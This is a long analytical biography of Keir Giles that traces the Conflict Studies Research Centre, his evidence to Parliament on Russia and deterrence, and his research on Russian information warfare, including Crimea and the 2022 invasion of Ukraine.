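# Keir Giles: career from the Conflict Studies Research Centre to Chatham House

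## Early career and the Ministry of Defence's Russia researchers, 1991 to 2010

Keir Giles is a British analyst of Russian military thinking and information warfare. He directs the Conflict Studies Research Centre (CSRC), a private research group that began as part of the Ministry of Defence, and has worked with Chatham House, a London policy institute, since 2013. People read him mainly for his explanations of how Russia's leaders and officers see war and the West. He has written these for governments and NATO and, since 2019, in books for the general public.

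### From flying to BBC Monitoring

Giles told the magazine UN Today that he had originally wanted to fly for the Royal Air Force (RAF), which taught him the basics but no longer needed him once the Cold War ended. He was studying Russian at the time, so he went to Crimea, where he flew and helped to run a company that introduced British and other European pilots to Soviet military aircraft. The earliest entry in his Chatham House profile, *Keir Giles*, is a directorship of Russ-Sky Ltd and A/O Aerokontsept from 1991 to 1993, which fits the Crimean business.

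The flying was seasonal, so Giles needed a job for the winter. He took one at BBC Monitoring, where he expected to stay six months but stayed 13 years. Chatham House dates his posts at BBC Monitoring from 1992 to 2006 but also lists a job in Moscow with the accounting firm Ernst & Young in 1994 and 1995, so he may have left the BBC for a time.

BBC Monitoring is the part of the BBC that gathers information from open sources for the British government. An open source is anything published or broadcast, such as a newspaper, a radio bulletin, a law, a budget or a general's speech. Monitoring staff follow this material in the original language, then translate and summarise what their customers need. Giles covered Russia and the other former Soviet states, including their military and economic affairs. Open-source analysts use the same kind of material, without secret intelligence, but compare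 many items to infer something that no single item states, such as whether an army can find enough recruits.

### The red team at Sandhurst

The Ministry of Defence had had a group doing that second kind of work since 1972, when it founded the Soviet Studies Research Centre at Sandhurst, the British Army's officer academy. In *About Us*, a history on its website, the present Conflict Studies Research Centre (CSRC) describes this forerunner as the original "Red Team", a group whose job is to think as the adversary does and explain that thinking to its own side. The centre's purpose was to judge accurately the threats and weaknesses of its adversary, the Soviet bloc.

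Charles Blandy, who became a research fellow at the centre after 28 years in the army, described the work in Times Higher Education. His first subjects were Soviet artillery, the ability of Soviet forces to keep fighting, and the mathematical methods that Soviet officers used to calculate a battle. The last subject shows how a red team's work differs from counting tanks and guns. A commander who uses a formula to decide how much artillery an attack needs will act on the result, even if a British officer would not trust the formula.

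In 1993 the centre changed its name to the Conflict Studies Research Centre (CSRC). The Soviet Union had gone, but its former territory had many conflicts of varying intensity, and few people in Britain knew the regions. According to Blandy, the centre's remit widened while its area of interest stayed much the same. It added economic, social and energy questions to its older work on military capability. CSRC also credits its staff and former staff with a "pivotal" part, behind the scenes, in bringing former Warsaw Pact countries into NATO, though its history gives no details.

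CSRC joined the Defence Academy, the ministry's college for officers and officials, when the academy opened in 2002. The defence minister Adam Ingram had told Parliament the year before that the academy would teach military and civilian students, mostly at postgraduate level, and carry out research on defence (Hansard, 2001). CSRC moved to the academy's main campus at Shrivenham in 2005, the same year Giles arrived.

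### How the centre reached its conclusions

The group still uses a logo inherited from the Soviet Studies Research Centre, with a red star and an acorn. By one of the Conflict Studies Research Centre's explanations, the acorn stands for the tiny pieces of information that its experts picked out of enormous volumes of censored Soviet publications. Blandy set out a procedure for the rest of the work, which he used on the Caucasus and the countries around the Caspian Sea.

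He began with each state's history and noted disputes that had not been fully resolved, such as those arising from Stalin-era deportations and the way Soviet planners had drawn internal borders. Next, he compared the states to find where conflict was possible and what might aggravate it, including rival oil pipeline routes and uncertainty over the legal status of the Caspian. He gave each issue a label (territorial, economic, environmental and so on), an intensity value and a date. He then arranged the results in four levels, from a bare statement of the issue down to the background and aggravating factors, so that a reader could look up one dispute or follow a trend over time.

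Blandy (2008), in *Azerbaijan*, later applied this kind of reasoning to one case, asking whether war over Nagornyy Karabakh was a realistic option for the Azerbaijani government. Ethnic Armenians held the territory and land around it under a 1994 ceasefire. The paper appeared under the name of the Advanced Research and Assessment Group (ARAG), the Defence Academy unit that had by then absorbed CSRC.

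Blandy looked first at the ceasefire line. By the end of 2007, shootings and clashes had risen to almost three times the earlier annual figures, and about 30 men had died during the year. After a fight of several hours in March 2008, the Armenian side reported eight Azerbaijani soldiers dead and the Azerbaijani side reported one. Blandy gave both figures without choosing between them. Analysts often cannot resolve such differences from open sources.

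He then considered the two sides' intentions. President Ilham Aliyev had said that his patience had limits and that Azerbaijan was entitled to restore its territory by any means "up to war". In a poll of Armenian citizens, nobody regarded Nagornyy Karabakh as part of Azerbaijan, although 79% wanted a peaceful settlement of its status. Azerbaijan's defence budget for 2007, funded by oil, was just over a billion US dollars, more than all of Armenia's public spending. The International Crisis Group, which studies conflicts, expected Azerbaijan's oil revenues to peak in 2012 and saw a danger that the Karabakh Armenians would strike before Azerbaijan had built up an overwhelming advantage.

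All of this pointed towards war, but Blandy judged the Azerbaijani army to be at a low state of readiness, poorly trained and ill-prepared for large-scale combat. He concluded that conflict was growing more likely and that domestic politics gave neither government a reason to conciliate. He did not say when a war would come, but his forecast is still useful to a government because he named the things to watch: the budget, the state of training and the rate of incidents on the line.

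CSRC says that its open-source work confirmed, and sometimes anticipated, conclusions that government agencies drew from classified material. Nobody outside government can check this, because the classified material is not public.

### Giles at the Defence Academy, 2005 to 2010

BBC Monitoring seconded Giles to CSRC in 2005, according to *Keir Giles*, a profile by The Alphen Group, a network of security specialists. The secondment explains why his BBC and CSRC posts overlap by a year in Chatham House's list, which gives him as a consultant to CSRC and its successor units until 2010. He came as a specialist in the human factors that influence Russian military and security affairs, according to *Keir Giles*, a profile by the Estonian defence institute ICDS. He wrote and advised for British and foreign government customers on Russian strategy and doctrine, Russia's relations with its neighbours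 in northern Europe, and the Russian view of cyber and information security, the subject for which he later became best known.

In October 2006 CSRC published Giles's paper *Where Have all the Soldiers Gone?* The following May the centre listed it as supporting material in written evidence to the House of Commons Foreign Affairs Committee. Of the four papers listed under demography, it was the one on military manpower. Parliament published the evidence in *Select Committee on Foreign Affairs Minutes of Evidence*. CSRC submitted the evidence under its own name, so the wording may not be Giles's.

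Russia planned to cut conscript service from two years to one in 2008 while keeping its armed forces the same size, so it would have to call up twice as many conscripts each year. But its population was shrinking, and there were already too few healthy 18-year-olds. Volunteers on paid contracts could have filled the gap, but the army was not attracting or keeping enough of them. CSRC therefore warned of disruption and upheaval in the armed forces around the time of the 2008 presidential election, and added that the Russian authorities had themselves acknowledged difficulties.

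In a later report on Russian conscription, the Norwegian defence research institute FFI (2010) found that Russia had gone ahead with twelve-month service and made exemptions harder to obtain. Stricter exemptions are one way to find extra conscripts, so the finding fits the shortage that CSRC described. It is not evidence for CSRC's bolder warning of upheaval around the election.

The same evidence indicates the outlook of the group Giles had joined. CSRC first stated that its views were not those of the government or the ministry, then told MPs that Western thinking about Russia needed a comprehensive reassessment. It wanted realism to replace partnership, which had been the guiding idea since the Cold War. It argued that Western governments had mistaken Russian weakness in the 1990s for consent, above all to NATO enlargement, and that Russians now saw the West very differently from how the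 West meant to appear.

### Two forecasts

The Conflict Studies Research Centre's own history lists two "notable predictions issued in print": that Dmitry Medvedev would succeed Vladimir Putin as president, and that Russia and Georgia would go to war in August 2008. It gives no title, author or date for either prediction, and the value of a forecast depends on such details.

Russia's constitution barred Putin from a third consecutive term, and Goldman (2008) wrote in *Russia’s 2008 Presidential Succession*, a briefing for the US Congress, that uncertainty about what would follow dominated Russian politics for most of 2007. Putin's naming of Medvedev on 10 December came as a surprise, according to *Putin’s Mini-Me*, a commentary from the European Council on Foreign Relations. An analyst who had picked Medvedev in print before that day had done well, although Medvedev was already a well-known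 candidate as a first deputy prime minister and protégé of Putin.

In its evidence to MPs in May 2007, CSRC did not predict who would succeed Putin as president. It thought the next president might struggle for authority over the rest of the elite and asked whether the security forces would hold together during the contest, but said such questions could not yet be answered. It correctly predicted that Putin would still have "enormous influence" after he ceased to be head of state. By the end of that year, he had made clear that he would become prime minister.

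The claim about Georgia is harder to reconcile with what CSRC told Parliament. The Congressional Research Service's *Russia-Georgia Conflict in August 2008* dates the start of the fighting to the evening of 7 August 2008, when Georgia and its breakaway region of South Ossetia accused each other of heavy shelling. Russia sent in aircraft and troops the next day. Fifteen months earlier, CSRC had written that in Russian policy the military instrument had "taken a back seat to the economic instrument". It said Russia was putting pressure on Georgia through gas and electricity supplies and through the two breakaway regions, but it did not forecast an invasion. CSRC did report some of the warning signs, without connecting them to Georgia: Russian forces were exercising more intensively than at any time since the Soviet period, the airborne troops were preparing to stop threats "even abroad", and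 a recent law allowed the pre-emptive use of force overseas.

Its researchers may have done so later. A library catalogue lists a 12-page paper by the Advanced Research and Assessment Group, *Georgia and Russia: a further deterioration in relations* (2008). It is number 08/22 in the series and Blandy's paper of May 2008 is 08/17, so it probably came out after May. If this is the paper CSRC means, the subtitle suggests a warning about a trend, which is weaker than a prediction of war in a given month. Until CSRC identifies the papers, its own claim is the only evidence for both predictions.

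Giles's own memory of the period is open to a similar doubt. He told UN Today that he and his colleagues had tried for years to explain that the Russian and European views of the world were irreconcilable and would inevitably lead to conflict. In 2007, CSRC was gloomier than the policy of the day, but it was not predicting inevitable conflict. It expected "a disagreeable relationship", regarded trade between Russia and Europe as a powerful obstacle to a new Cold War, and hoped that Russians would in time see that the threats to their security were not so different from Britain's.

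### Absorption and closure

CSRC lost its separate identity in stages. The evidence of May 2007 has both CSRC's and ARAG's names at its head, so CSRC had been absorbed by then. A year later, only ARAG's name appears on the cover of Blandy's paper. The unit changed its name once more before it closed. Former members call its last form the Research and Assessment Branch on the home page of the Conflict Studies Research Centre, whereas Chatham House calls it the "Research and Analysis Branch". The former members are more likely to be right, since they worked there.

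The link between CSRC's members and the Defence Academy ended in "early 2010", according to CSRC's history, and The Alphen Group dates the closure of the academy's research on Russia to April that year. Giles says the centre closed "partly because Russia was no longer considered a priority". His wording allows for other reasons, and he is not a neutral witness to the closing of his own office. If he is right, the ministry reached that view of Russia less than two years after the war in Georgia. Giles took key members of the team into the private sector, where they set up CSRC again under its old name.

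## An independent centre and Chatham House, 2010 to 2026

### The private CSRC

Since 2010 Giles has run the Conflict Studies Research Centre (CSRC) as a limited company. CSRC states on its home page that it draws its members from the ministry's former open-source research groups, which probably describes the founders better than later members. *CSRC Key Personnel*, an undated selection of core members, profiles ten people, and only three of the profiles mention work at the Defence Academy. The three are Giles, his fellow director Shima Keene, who works on terrorist finance, and Mohammed El-Katiri, who covers the Gulf and North Africa.

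Among the other members, Valeriy Akimenko spent 25 years at BBC Monitoring, following first Ukraine and then Russia. Stefan Forss advised the Finnish foreign ministry on arms control and new weapons. Steve Tatham served in the British armed forces for nearly 30 years and specialises in influencing foreign audiences. Kim Hartmann supplies technical knowledge for the group's work on computer security. Several members have other jobs, so CSRC looks more like a network of consultants than an office with a permanent staff. El-Katiri, for example, was advising the defence ministry of the United Arab Emirates, and Mathieu Boulègue was working for a commercial intelligence company.

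The group sells research papers, briefings, bulletins, workshops and foreign-language media monitoring, according to the Conflict Studies Research Centre's *Services*. It also hires out its experts as advisers or guest lecturers and introduces customers to its senior contacts in Britain and abroad. It still works from unclassified sources, and Giles told MPs in 2016 that it was doing "the same thing in the private sector".

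The old centre had one employer, which was also its main reader. The new Conflict Studies Research Centre says it supplies "commercial and government customers at will". It can therefore choose its work and criticise the ministry, but it also has to find buyers. Its members often publish through other institutions. The top two items on its publications list were published by Chatham House in December 2023 and by the Center for European Policy Analysis, a Washington policy institute, in January 2024.

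CSRC does not name its customers, so outsiders cannot tell how much of its income comes from governments, or from which ones. The filing history in Companies House's *Conflict Studies Research Centre Ltd* shows that it filed "micro company" accounts for every financial year from 2017 to 2023. To qualify in those years, a firm had to meet two of three limits: turnover of up to £632,000, assets of up to £316,000 and up to ten employees. Such firms need not publish a profit and loss account. The register also lists Giles as a "person with significant control", which usually means that he holds more than a quarter of the shares or votes.

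### His titles at Chatham House

Giles began working with Chatham House in 2013. James Sherr, a former head of the institute's Russia and Eurasia Programme, had arrived before him from the ministry's CSRC, where he had spent 15 years.

On 1 March 2016 Giles told MPs he was an associate fellow of that programme, in evidence published as the House of Commons Defence Committee's *Russia* (2016). The College of Europe, a postgraduate institute, later described him as a Senior Consulting Fellow with the Europe and Russia Programme at Chatham House, in an undated biography that lists his book of late 2024 as his most recent. Associate and consulting fellows are outside specialists who contribute to a programme's research while earning their living elsewhere. Boulègue, for instance, was a consulting fellow at Chatham House while freelancing and holding fellowships at two other institutes.

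By mid-2026 the public descriptions of Giles's position conflicted:

- In June, Chatham House listed him as an associate fellow of the Russia and Eurasia Programme. The page has no date and gives a 2022 book as his latest, so at least part of it was out of date.
- Also in June, the Estonian institute ICDS had him as an associate fellow of the same programme at Chatham House. This undated profile does mention the 2024 book.
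- In July, his publisher Hurst called him a "former senior fellow" with the programme at Chatham House. This biography has no date either, but Hurst seems to have written it for a book after the 2024 one, which would make it the newest of the three.

It is unclear whether Giles still had a post at Chatham House in December 2026. Hurst's wording suggests that he had left, but the institute's page still listed him in June.

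### Intentions and capabilities

Giles gave evidence to the House of Commons Defence Committee on 24 June 2014, three months after Russia annexed Crimea. He told its members that he had been "on MOD time" when he last spoke to the committee about the Russian military. The committee's transcript, *Towards the next Defence and Security Review* (2014), shows how freely he could now speak. He answered "No" when an MP asked whether the government understood Putin and today's Russia deeply enough.

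His main argument was that Russia's intentions had not changed but its capabilities had. When the Baltic states joined NATO in 2004, he said, Russia protested as loudly as it did over Ukraine ten years later, but it lacked the means to do much about it. Oil revenues then paid for the capabilities it had lacked. He repeated the argument in March 2016, when the Conservative MP James Gray pointed out that Russia had recently been on friendly terms with NATO and might be again in two years. Giles disagreed "absolutely" that Russia's attitude had changed, saying that it had merely become able to act on "its persistent intentions".

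Łukasz Kulesa, research director of the European Leadership Network, a London policy group, gave evidence alongside him and partly supported his view. Russia's military doctrine had already described NATO's enlargement as a danger in 2010, when the two sides were still cooperating over Afghanistan. But a claim about fixed intentions is hard to test, because an analyst can always say that Russia cooperates only while it is too weak to do otherwise and attacks once it is strong enough.

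The argument also makes it essential to judge capabilities correctly, and Giles admitted that his centre had misjudged Russia's. Russia had begun to overhaul its armed forces after the 2008 war in Georgia exposed their failings. The forces had reached their present state, he said, "despite predictions from our centre, among others" that this would take much longer. He put the speed down to an unprecedented effort, a great deal of money and ruthless management. The decision-makers had security backgrounds and ignored those who called the programme unaffordable. Kulesa was less impressed. By the Russian ministry's own figures, 47% of the forces had modern equipment at the end of 2015, and they were still short of men.

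### Five objectives, and whether there was a plan

Gray also asked why Russia had gone to such trouble. Giles warned against looking for one overriding aim and named five that overlapped:

- to keep Putin's leadership in power
- to prevail in a conflict with the West that, in Russian eyes, had already begun
- to restore Russia's status and influence as a global power
- to keep control of the countries around it, by political and economic means if not by force
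- to break the unity of the West, whether in NATO or in the European Union, because its members could not stand up to Russia individually

Sherr thought all of this served a single aim, to break out of what Russia's leaders saw as encirclement. Kulesa accepted the general objectives but said, "I don't believe there is any grand plan." Russia reacted to what it saw as crises, as in Ukraine, and took chances when they arose. In Syria, he said, it had seen an opening to enter Middle Eastern politics and make the United States deal with it as a partner.

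Giles and Kulesa differed on how much an analyst can foresee, but their views were closer than they sound, because Giles had not claimed that Russia followed a timetable. He told the committee that people often wrongly called Russia unpredictable. If Kulesa was right, a red team can identify Russia's aims but will often fail to predict its next action.

The events of 2014 support Kulesa's view. Igor Sutyagin, of the defence institute RUSI, told the same committee that the Kremlin had first planned to set up a semi-puppet state in Crimea and influence Ukraine through it, and annexed the peninsula only when it saw how much it could gain and how little it would lose. In his view, nobody could have predicted the annexation, because it was not the original plan. Giles said in June 2014 that Russia was achieving all it needed in eastern Ukraine without sending in its main forces. Regular Russian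 troops entered in large numbers that August, after Ukraine's army had gained ground. In 2016 Giles described this as "a major cross-border invasion".

### The dispute over "hybrid warfare"

That invasion was one of his reasons for objecting to the term "hybrid warfare", the Western label for mixing military force with covert, political, economic and information methods. He told MPs in 2016 that it was "highly misleading" to suggest that this was all Russia was doing. Western governments had treated the war in Ukraine as an irregular conflict, although conventional troops had set the front line roughly where it still ran.

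His other reason was that the term did not match Russian thinking. Sherr said that Russian staff officers regard what the West calls hybrid, conventional and nuclear war as parts of one whole. Robert Pszczel, who had run NATO's information office in Moscow, added that the day before, General Valery Gerasimov, chief of the Russian General Staff, had described hybrid warfare as something the West was doing to Russia.

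Giles also rejected the "Gerasimov doctrine", a name Western writers had given to ideas in an article by General Gerasimov. In 2014, however, he had called the article "a manual for the new Russian way of war" and said it showed what the West could have countered early on in Ukraine. The other witness that day, Edward Lucas of The Economist, found the scheme too neat and thought Russia would use whatever worked, in any order. By 2016 Giles had become more sceptical himself.

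The government kept the term. In September 2016 it told the committee that Russia's combination of tools was "commonly known as hybrid warfare", and it quoted NATO's definition, which covers both conventional and non-conventional means. That definition answers, at least on paper, Giles's complaint that tanks were being forgotten, but not his complaint that Russians do not divide war up in this way. A shared label still has practical uses. NATO had already adopted a hybrid warfare strategy, with plans for detecting covert attacks, tracing them to their source and making member states harder to disrupt. Even CSRC lists hybrid warfare among its members' areas of expertise.

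### Britain's lost expertise on Russia

Giles told MPs in 2014 that, "at desk level", defence intelligence had two people studying Russian military policy, and that the number of people helping them had just fallen from three to one. The Ministry of Defence had abolished its Ukraine desk post two years earlier. When it needed someone to cover Ukraine, he said, it borrowed the south Caucasus officer and hoped that nothing would happen in that region meanwhile.

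He wanted the government to rebuild this capability with help from Russia's neighbours and from British specialists who had left the ministry. He was one of those specialists and sold their services, so he had an interest in the proposal. He also said the old centre had predicted the exchange of the presidency between Putin and Medvedev "both times", a larger claim than CSRC makes in its own history. The second exchange became public only in September 2011, more than a year after the centre closed, and he did not say where the prediction had appeared.

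Other witnesses shared his view of the decline. The House of Commons Defence Committee's report *Russia* (July 2016) quoted the independent analyst Bobo Lo, who said that Japan's foreign ministry had about 200 Russia specialists and that Britain's was "lucky" to have ten. The Foreign Office replied that it had a cadre of 400 officials for eastern Europe and central Asia, and the Ministry of Defence said it had about 40 full-time staff working on Russia. The committee noted that the cadre dated only from 2015 and questioned how many of the 400 knew Russia in depth or spoke fluent Russian. It concluded that British expertise had "withered on the vine".

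The committee also thought that hiring more experts would not be enough. Andrew Monaghan of Chatham House had told it that specialists did brief officials on what was coming, but their advice hit a "glass ceiling" because officials assumed Russians wanted what the West wanted. This complicates Giles's account, because the ministry might have ignored his centre's advice even if it had kept the centre open.

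The government listed improvements in its reply, which the House of Commons Defence Committee published that September. The Ministry of Defence had set up a policy unit for Russia in 2015 and added staff in defence intelligence. The Foreign Office had increased its Russian-speaking posts in the region by 30% since 2010 and lengthened its minimum language training from 11 months to 14. The committee had asked how long the specialists had worked on Russia, but the government answered only that the new unit included people who had done so "for several years".

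The trade publication Naval Technology reported in 2024 that the number of Russian specialists in the Ministry of Defence and the forces had since risen, from 81 in September 2018 to 163 in January 2024. Over the same period the number of Arabic specialists fell from 196 to 99. The figures cover people with a current language qualification at a set level and those who teach languages to defence staff. Giles had told MPs that nobody could understand Russian thinking without the language, so the increase in Russian specialists is progress by his standard. But the figures do not include how many of the 163 analyse Russia, or whether ministers listen to them.

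### Three papers on deterrence

Giles developed the same ideas in three papers for Chatham House. *Russia's 'New' Tools for Confronting the West* came out in March 2016, the month of his second appearance. The word "New" is in inverted commas because Giles argued that much of what had startled Western governments in Ukraine was old practice. He argued that Russia had now rebuilt its army and its means of information warfare well enough to use it.

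If Russia's aims do not change, other countries can only affect what it thinks it can get away with. *What Deters Russia* (2021) draws principles from the West's past successes and failures in deterring Russia. Its central idea is that Russia holds back when an opponent has both the strength and the evident will to resist, and presses on when it expects concessions. Giles had told MPs much the same in 2014. He said that Western governments had soon gone back to normal business after the war in Georgia, which taught Moscow that any penalty would be temporary. He also thought that even a symbolic NATO force in the Baltic states would prevent an incursion, because Russia knew its conventional forces were inferior and did not want to fight NATO.

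*Russian Nuclear Intimidation* (2023) examines how Russia deters the West. Chatham House summarises it as an account of Russia's "successful campaigns" of nuclear threats. In this view, the threats succeed without Russia using a nuclear weapon because they make Western governments limit their response to Russian aggression.

Kulesa had made a similar point to MPs in 2016. He doubted that Russia would attack an alliance that included three nuclear powers, but he thought it wanted the allies to believe that it might, so that they would quarrel. Giles cautioned on that occasion that Russia builds nuclear weapons into its operational planning and does not treat them as an almost unthinkable last resort. The two positions are compatible, but Giles's caution is a reason not to dismiss the threats as bluff. Chatham House's *Russia's Kaliningrad threats show the value of Baltic preparedness* (2026)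 advises taking Moscow's nuclear rhetoric seriously, and ranks territorial incursions and "grey zone" attacks, which stop short of open war, as equally serious threats.

People who worry more about escalation object that a policy of firmness can fail even if Russia does not want a war. In 2014 Gray told Giles that troops in the Baltic states were fine as long as Russia did nothing, but that if it did act, Britain would be in a conventional war with a nuclear power. Giles replied that the troops would be there so that Russia did not act. His reply does not address the risk of a war starting by accident. The analyst John Lough told the committee in 2016 that the West had no system for communicating clearly with the Russians, and that things could "very easily go wrong" in incidents such as the recent low passes by Russian aircraft over an American warship. The committee expected Russia to match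 any NATO build-up on its border, which would increase the risk of a miscalculation.

Some of Giles's own evidence strengthens this objection. He told MPs in 2014 that Russians were as prone to misread Western intentions as the West was to misread theirs. In 2016 he said that Moscow would have taken a BBC programme about a war with Russia as an official statement of British intent. A government that makes that mistake may also misread the deployment of a battalion. The committee wanted both deterrence and dialogue, and by September 2016 Britain had set up a direct line between its operational headquarters and Russia's to reduce the risk of accidents.

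## Research on information warfare for NATO bodies, and the 2025 attack on his email

### Writing for NATO from outside

Three bodies linked to NATO published Giles's research on information warfare. The NATO Defense College in Rome belongs to the alliance and trains its senior officers and officials. The Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence in Tallinn and the Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga are accredited by NATO and paid for by member states, but they are outside NATO's command structure. The Tallinn centre dates from 2008 and hosted the work on the Tallinn Manual, a guide to how international law applies to cyber warfare, according to NATO CCD COE's *International Cyber Norms*.

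Giles wrote for all three as an outsider. The college published his *Handbook of Russian Information Warfare* (2016) with an author's note introducing him as an associate fellow of Chatham House who also worked with CSRC, and a disclaimer that the opinions were his own and not necessarily NATO's. At a later Chatham House event, the moderator still called the book "NATO's Handbook of Russian Information Warfare". The college had encouraged this mistake by stating, just above the disclaimer, that its research papers "convey NATO's positions" to a wider audience.

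### Two vocabularies

Giles's early papers for the Tallinn centre's annual conference were about terminology. Russia had won its 2008 war with Georgia on the ground, but some in its armed forces thought they had lost the "information war". Russian commentators therefore called for a new branch, the "Information Troops". In *Information Troops*, Giles (2011) asked whether this meant a Russian cyber command and found that the branch did not yet exist. The proposal was broader than "cyber command" suggests. As he later explained, the troops would have included journalists, linguists and specialists in psychological operations as well as hackers.

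Giles (2012), in *Russia’s Public Stance on Cyberspace Issues*, discussed diplomacy and Russia's deep concern about information that no state controls. The same year, in the Portuguese journal Nação e Defesa, Giles (2012) wrote that the two sides defined even basic terms differently, which severely hampered cooperation. He quoted Russia's communications minister, Igor Shchegolev, as saying that "not everybody always understands what rules we are following". Giles and Hagestad (2013), in *Divided by a common language*, added Chinese to the comparison. Britain and the United States had just shown more interest in working with Russia and China on cyber security, and Giles and Hagestad warned that this would be extremely difficult without agreed definitions.

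The term "information weapon" shows the difficulty. A Western official is likely to think of malicious code, such as the Stuxnet program that damaged Iranian centrifuges. In Russian usage the term also covers anything that works on people's minds, so a news report can be a weapon. If Russia and a Western country promised not to use information weapons against each other, the Western government might think it had agreed only to leave Russian computers alone, but Moscow could accuse it of breaking the promise by broadcasting news in Russian. Such an accusation is plausible, since the Russian authorities blamed the protests over the 2011 parliamentary election on an American information campaign.

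Khasanova points out in *Conceptual Discrepancies in Russian and Western Approaches to the International Regulation* that, after more than two decades of negotiations, Russia still says "information space" where Western countries say "cyberspace".

### The Handbook's account of Russian thinking

The *Handbook* brought this work together for NATO servicemen and officials who had never studied Russian ideas about war. The NATO Defense College's *New Research Division Publication* (2016) announced it on 23 November, two weeks after the American presidential election, and called it "especially topical". Giles worked from public material, as CSRC always had. He translated passages from Russian military journals, conference papers and a General Staff academy glossary, and included lists of further reading. A commentary from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American policy institute, said the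 book deserved a broader audience.

Giles explains that Russian theorists regard information warfare as a constant activity, whatever the state of relations with the other country. They also define information broadly. It can be on a computer, in a newspaper or in somebody's head, and the same ideas about attacking it apply in each case, so they see feeding false data into a network and planting a false story in the press as similar acts. Russian writers use the phrase "cyber warfare" mainly for what foreigners do, not as a category of their own, so a researcher who searches their work for "cyber" will mostly find accounts of Western doctrine.

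Russian theory divides information warfare into information-technical warfare, which targets the systems that collect, process and transmit information, and information-psychological warfare, which targets soldiers and the population. According to a textbook by Vladimir Kvachkov, a former military intelligence officer, psychological warfare goes on permanently, while technical warfare takes place in wars and armed conflicts. Giles adds, however, that some technical operations also continue in peacetime, and that hacking can serve psychological ends, for example when someone steals emails to embarrass their owner.

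He lists five kinds of aim, starting with the most ambitious:

- Strategic victory means bringing down a government or winning a conflict with little or no fighting. The "ultimate prize" would be to stop NATO from agreeing to defend a member under attack.
- Reflexive control means leading an opponent to choose, apparently freely, what Russia wants him to choose.
- A permissive environment is a climate of opinion abroad in which people accept Russia's version of events and object less to what it does.
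- Subversion weakens another society over the long term, without necessarily having a specific goal.
- Defence, as Moscow understands it, includes controlling what Russians themselves read and watch.

Giles explains reflexive control by quoting his former colleague Charles Blandy. In Blandy's account, the Russian General Staff first decides on the outcome and works backwards to the present. It then gives the opponent reasons that will lead him logically to the intended decision. It can do this by threatening force, by influencing his goals or his view of the situation, or by choosing when he has to decide. Giles compares the process to a barrister's cross-examination, in which each answer removes another option until only bad ones are left. Blandy thought that Russia had done this to Georgia before the 2008 war.

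Giles's example of a permissive environment is weaker. In 2016 the Canadian broadcaster CBC told its audience that a treaty with Russia barred NATO from basing troops near the Russian border. Giles said this was a misreading of the NATO-Russia Founding Act that Russia would like people to accept. The broadcast shows a Russian argument reaching a large audience with the authority of a national broadcaster. But Giles does not trace the error to a Russian campaign, and a journalist could have misread the Act without outside influence.

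### Methods, and the case of Crimea

Russia's methods range from plain lies to burying important facts under a mass of trivial ones. It runs websites that imitate real news outlets, and uses both paid commenters ("trolls") and automated accounts. It also circulates forged documents and claims that hackers obtained them. Giles thought this worked because editors found the hacking story exciting and published before checking the documents.

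Some falsehoods are not meant to convince. On a visit to Finland in July 2016, Putin said that Russia had pulled its troops back 1,500 kilometres from the Finnish border, which would have left most of European Russia undefended. Giles argued that many contradictory stories can wear down people's trust in all sources. If so, refuting the stories one at a time takes a lot of work and achieves little.

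His clearest case is the seizure of Crimea in 2014. Russian forces occupied the internet exchange point in Simferopol, where networks pass traffic to one another, and disrupted the cable links to the mainland. This helped give Russia what Giles calls "total information dominance" on the peninsula without an expensive cyber weapon. In Russian theory, the raid, the network and the broadcasts belong together, whereas a Western staff might have assigned them separately to special forces, cyber specialists and a press office.

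Giles had already seen a hint of this in a 2011 Russian defence ministry paper, which mentioned deploying forces to provide "information security" on the territory of other states. In his 2012 Tallinn paper, he took this to include units that would attack an enemy's communications. Crimea was an easy place to try the idea, however, because Russia already had a naval base and troops there.

### One doctrine or many texts?

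The *Handbook* quotes authors from the mid-1990s to 2016, who may have shared a doctrine, or Giles may have assembled one from their work. He relies especially on articles that Sergey Chekinov, a retired colonel, wrote with S. A. Bogdanov. He argues that because Chekinov headed the General Staff academy's centre for strategic research, his articles were a good guide to thinking there, but this does not show that commanders acted on them.

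A harder problem is that most of these authors claimed to be describing what the West does to Russia. One passage in the *Handbook* explains how to set up a foreign campaign group that discredits a country's government and army, buys up its media and gets its own people elected. Giles includes it under Russian subversion, but its authors presented it as a hostile plan against Russia. He acknowledges this and replies that Russia has adopted what it believes to be Western practice. He may well be right, but such a text alone cannot show whether its author was making a plan or describing a fear. His argument depends on matching the texts with what Russia did, as he does for Crimea.

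Giles also acknowledges that "reflexive control" now appears far more often in Western writing about Russia than in Russian sources. He left out the question of which Russian agency does what because the answers available from open sources were "largely speculative".

### What the invasion of Ukraine changed

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 tested such accounts. In a paper that year for the Carnegie Endowment, an American policy institute, Gavin Wilde reviewed three decades of Russian theory to explain why the cyber operations had fallen short of Western expectations. He judged that Russia's Information Operations Troops were still at an early stage and better suited to countering propaganda than to attacking networks. He also doubted that "nebulous notions" of an unending information struggle were much use to officers planning a campaign with tanks, infantry and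 aircraft.

A year later, Giles (2023) quoted Wilde's doubt and responded to it in *Russian cyber and information warfare in practice*. He wrote that Russia wants cyber operations to serve both as a permanent strategic tool and as support for troops in battle. His answer explains Russia's intentions, but it does not show that its forces could do both at once, which was the point in dispute.

Chatham House published the paper on 14 December 2023. It covers reports up to the end of June that year, and Giles warns that much of the technical evidence is secret and that Ukraine hid its setbacks well. His example is Ukraine's Turkish-made Bayraktar drones, which were prominent early in the war and then almost vanished from the battlefield. Google said this was because Russian hackers had spied on the manufacturer and learned how to disable the drones. But Russian air defences had also recovered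 from their chaotic start, and Mali, a country friendly to Russia, had received the same drones and could have passed on advice.

Much of what specialists had predicted did happen. Russia tried to cut off communications, sent deceptive messages to people's own devices and combined hacking with physical attacks. Just before the invasion it attacked Viasat's KA-SAT satellite network. Its troops arrived with lists of the names, telephone numbers and addresses of officials, journalists, activists and veterans, and began rounding these people up as soon as they controlled a town. Giles considered these lists the clearest evidence that Russia had prepared its information operations in advance. They also led him to warn other countries to protect personal data, because its capture in Ukraine had led to deaths.

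The expectation that a devastating cyber campaign would help Russia win quickly proved wrong. Giles attributes this partly to Russia's own planning. Its leaders thought Ukraine would fall without a fight, so they held back from destroying networks they expected to take over. Google found that Russian hackers had also wasted access they had gained to Ukrainian systems months earlier. The hackers later turned to cruder attacks that needed less preparation.

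Ukraine's defence was the other part. Ukraine had been under Russian attack since 2014 and had used the time to study Russian methods and strengthen its systems. Private companies also helped. Google protected the news site Ukrainska Pravda, and then 2,300 others, against attacks that flood a website with traffic. A technology executive told a meeting in Tallinn that people in the Kremlin had "pressed the button with glee" and pressed it again when nothing happened.

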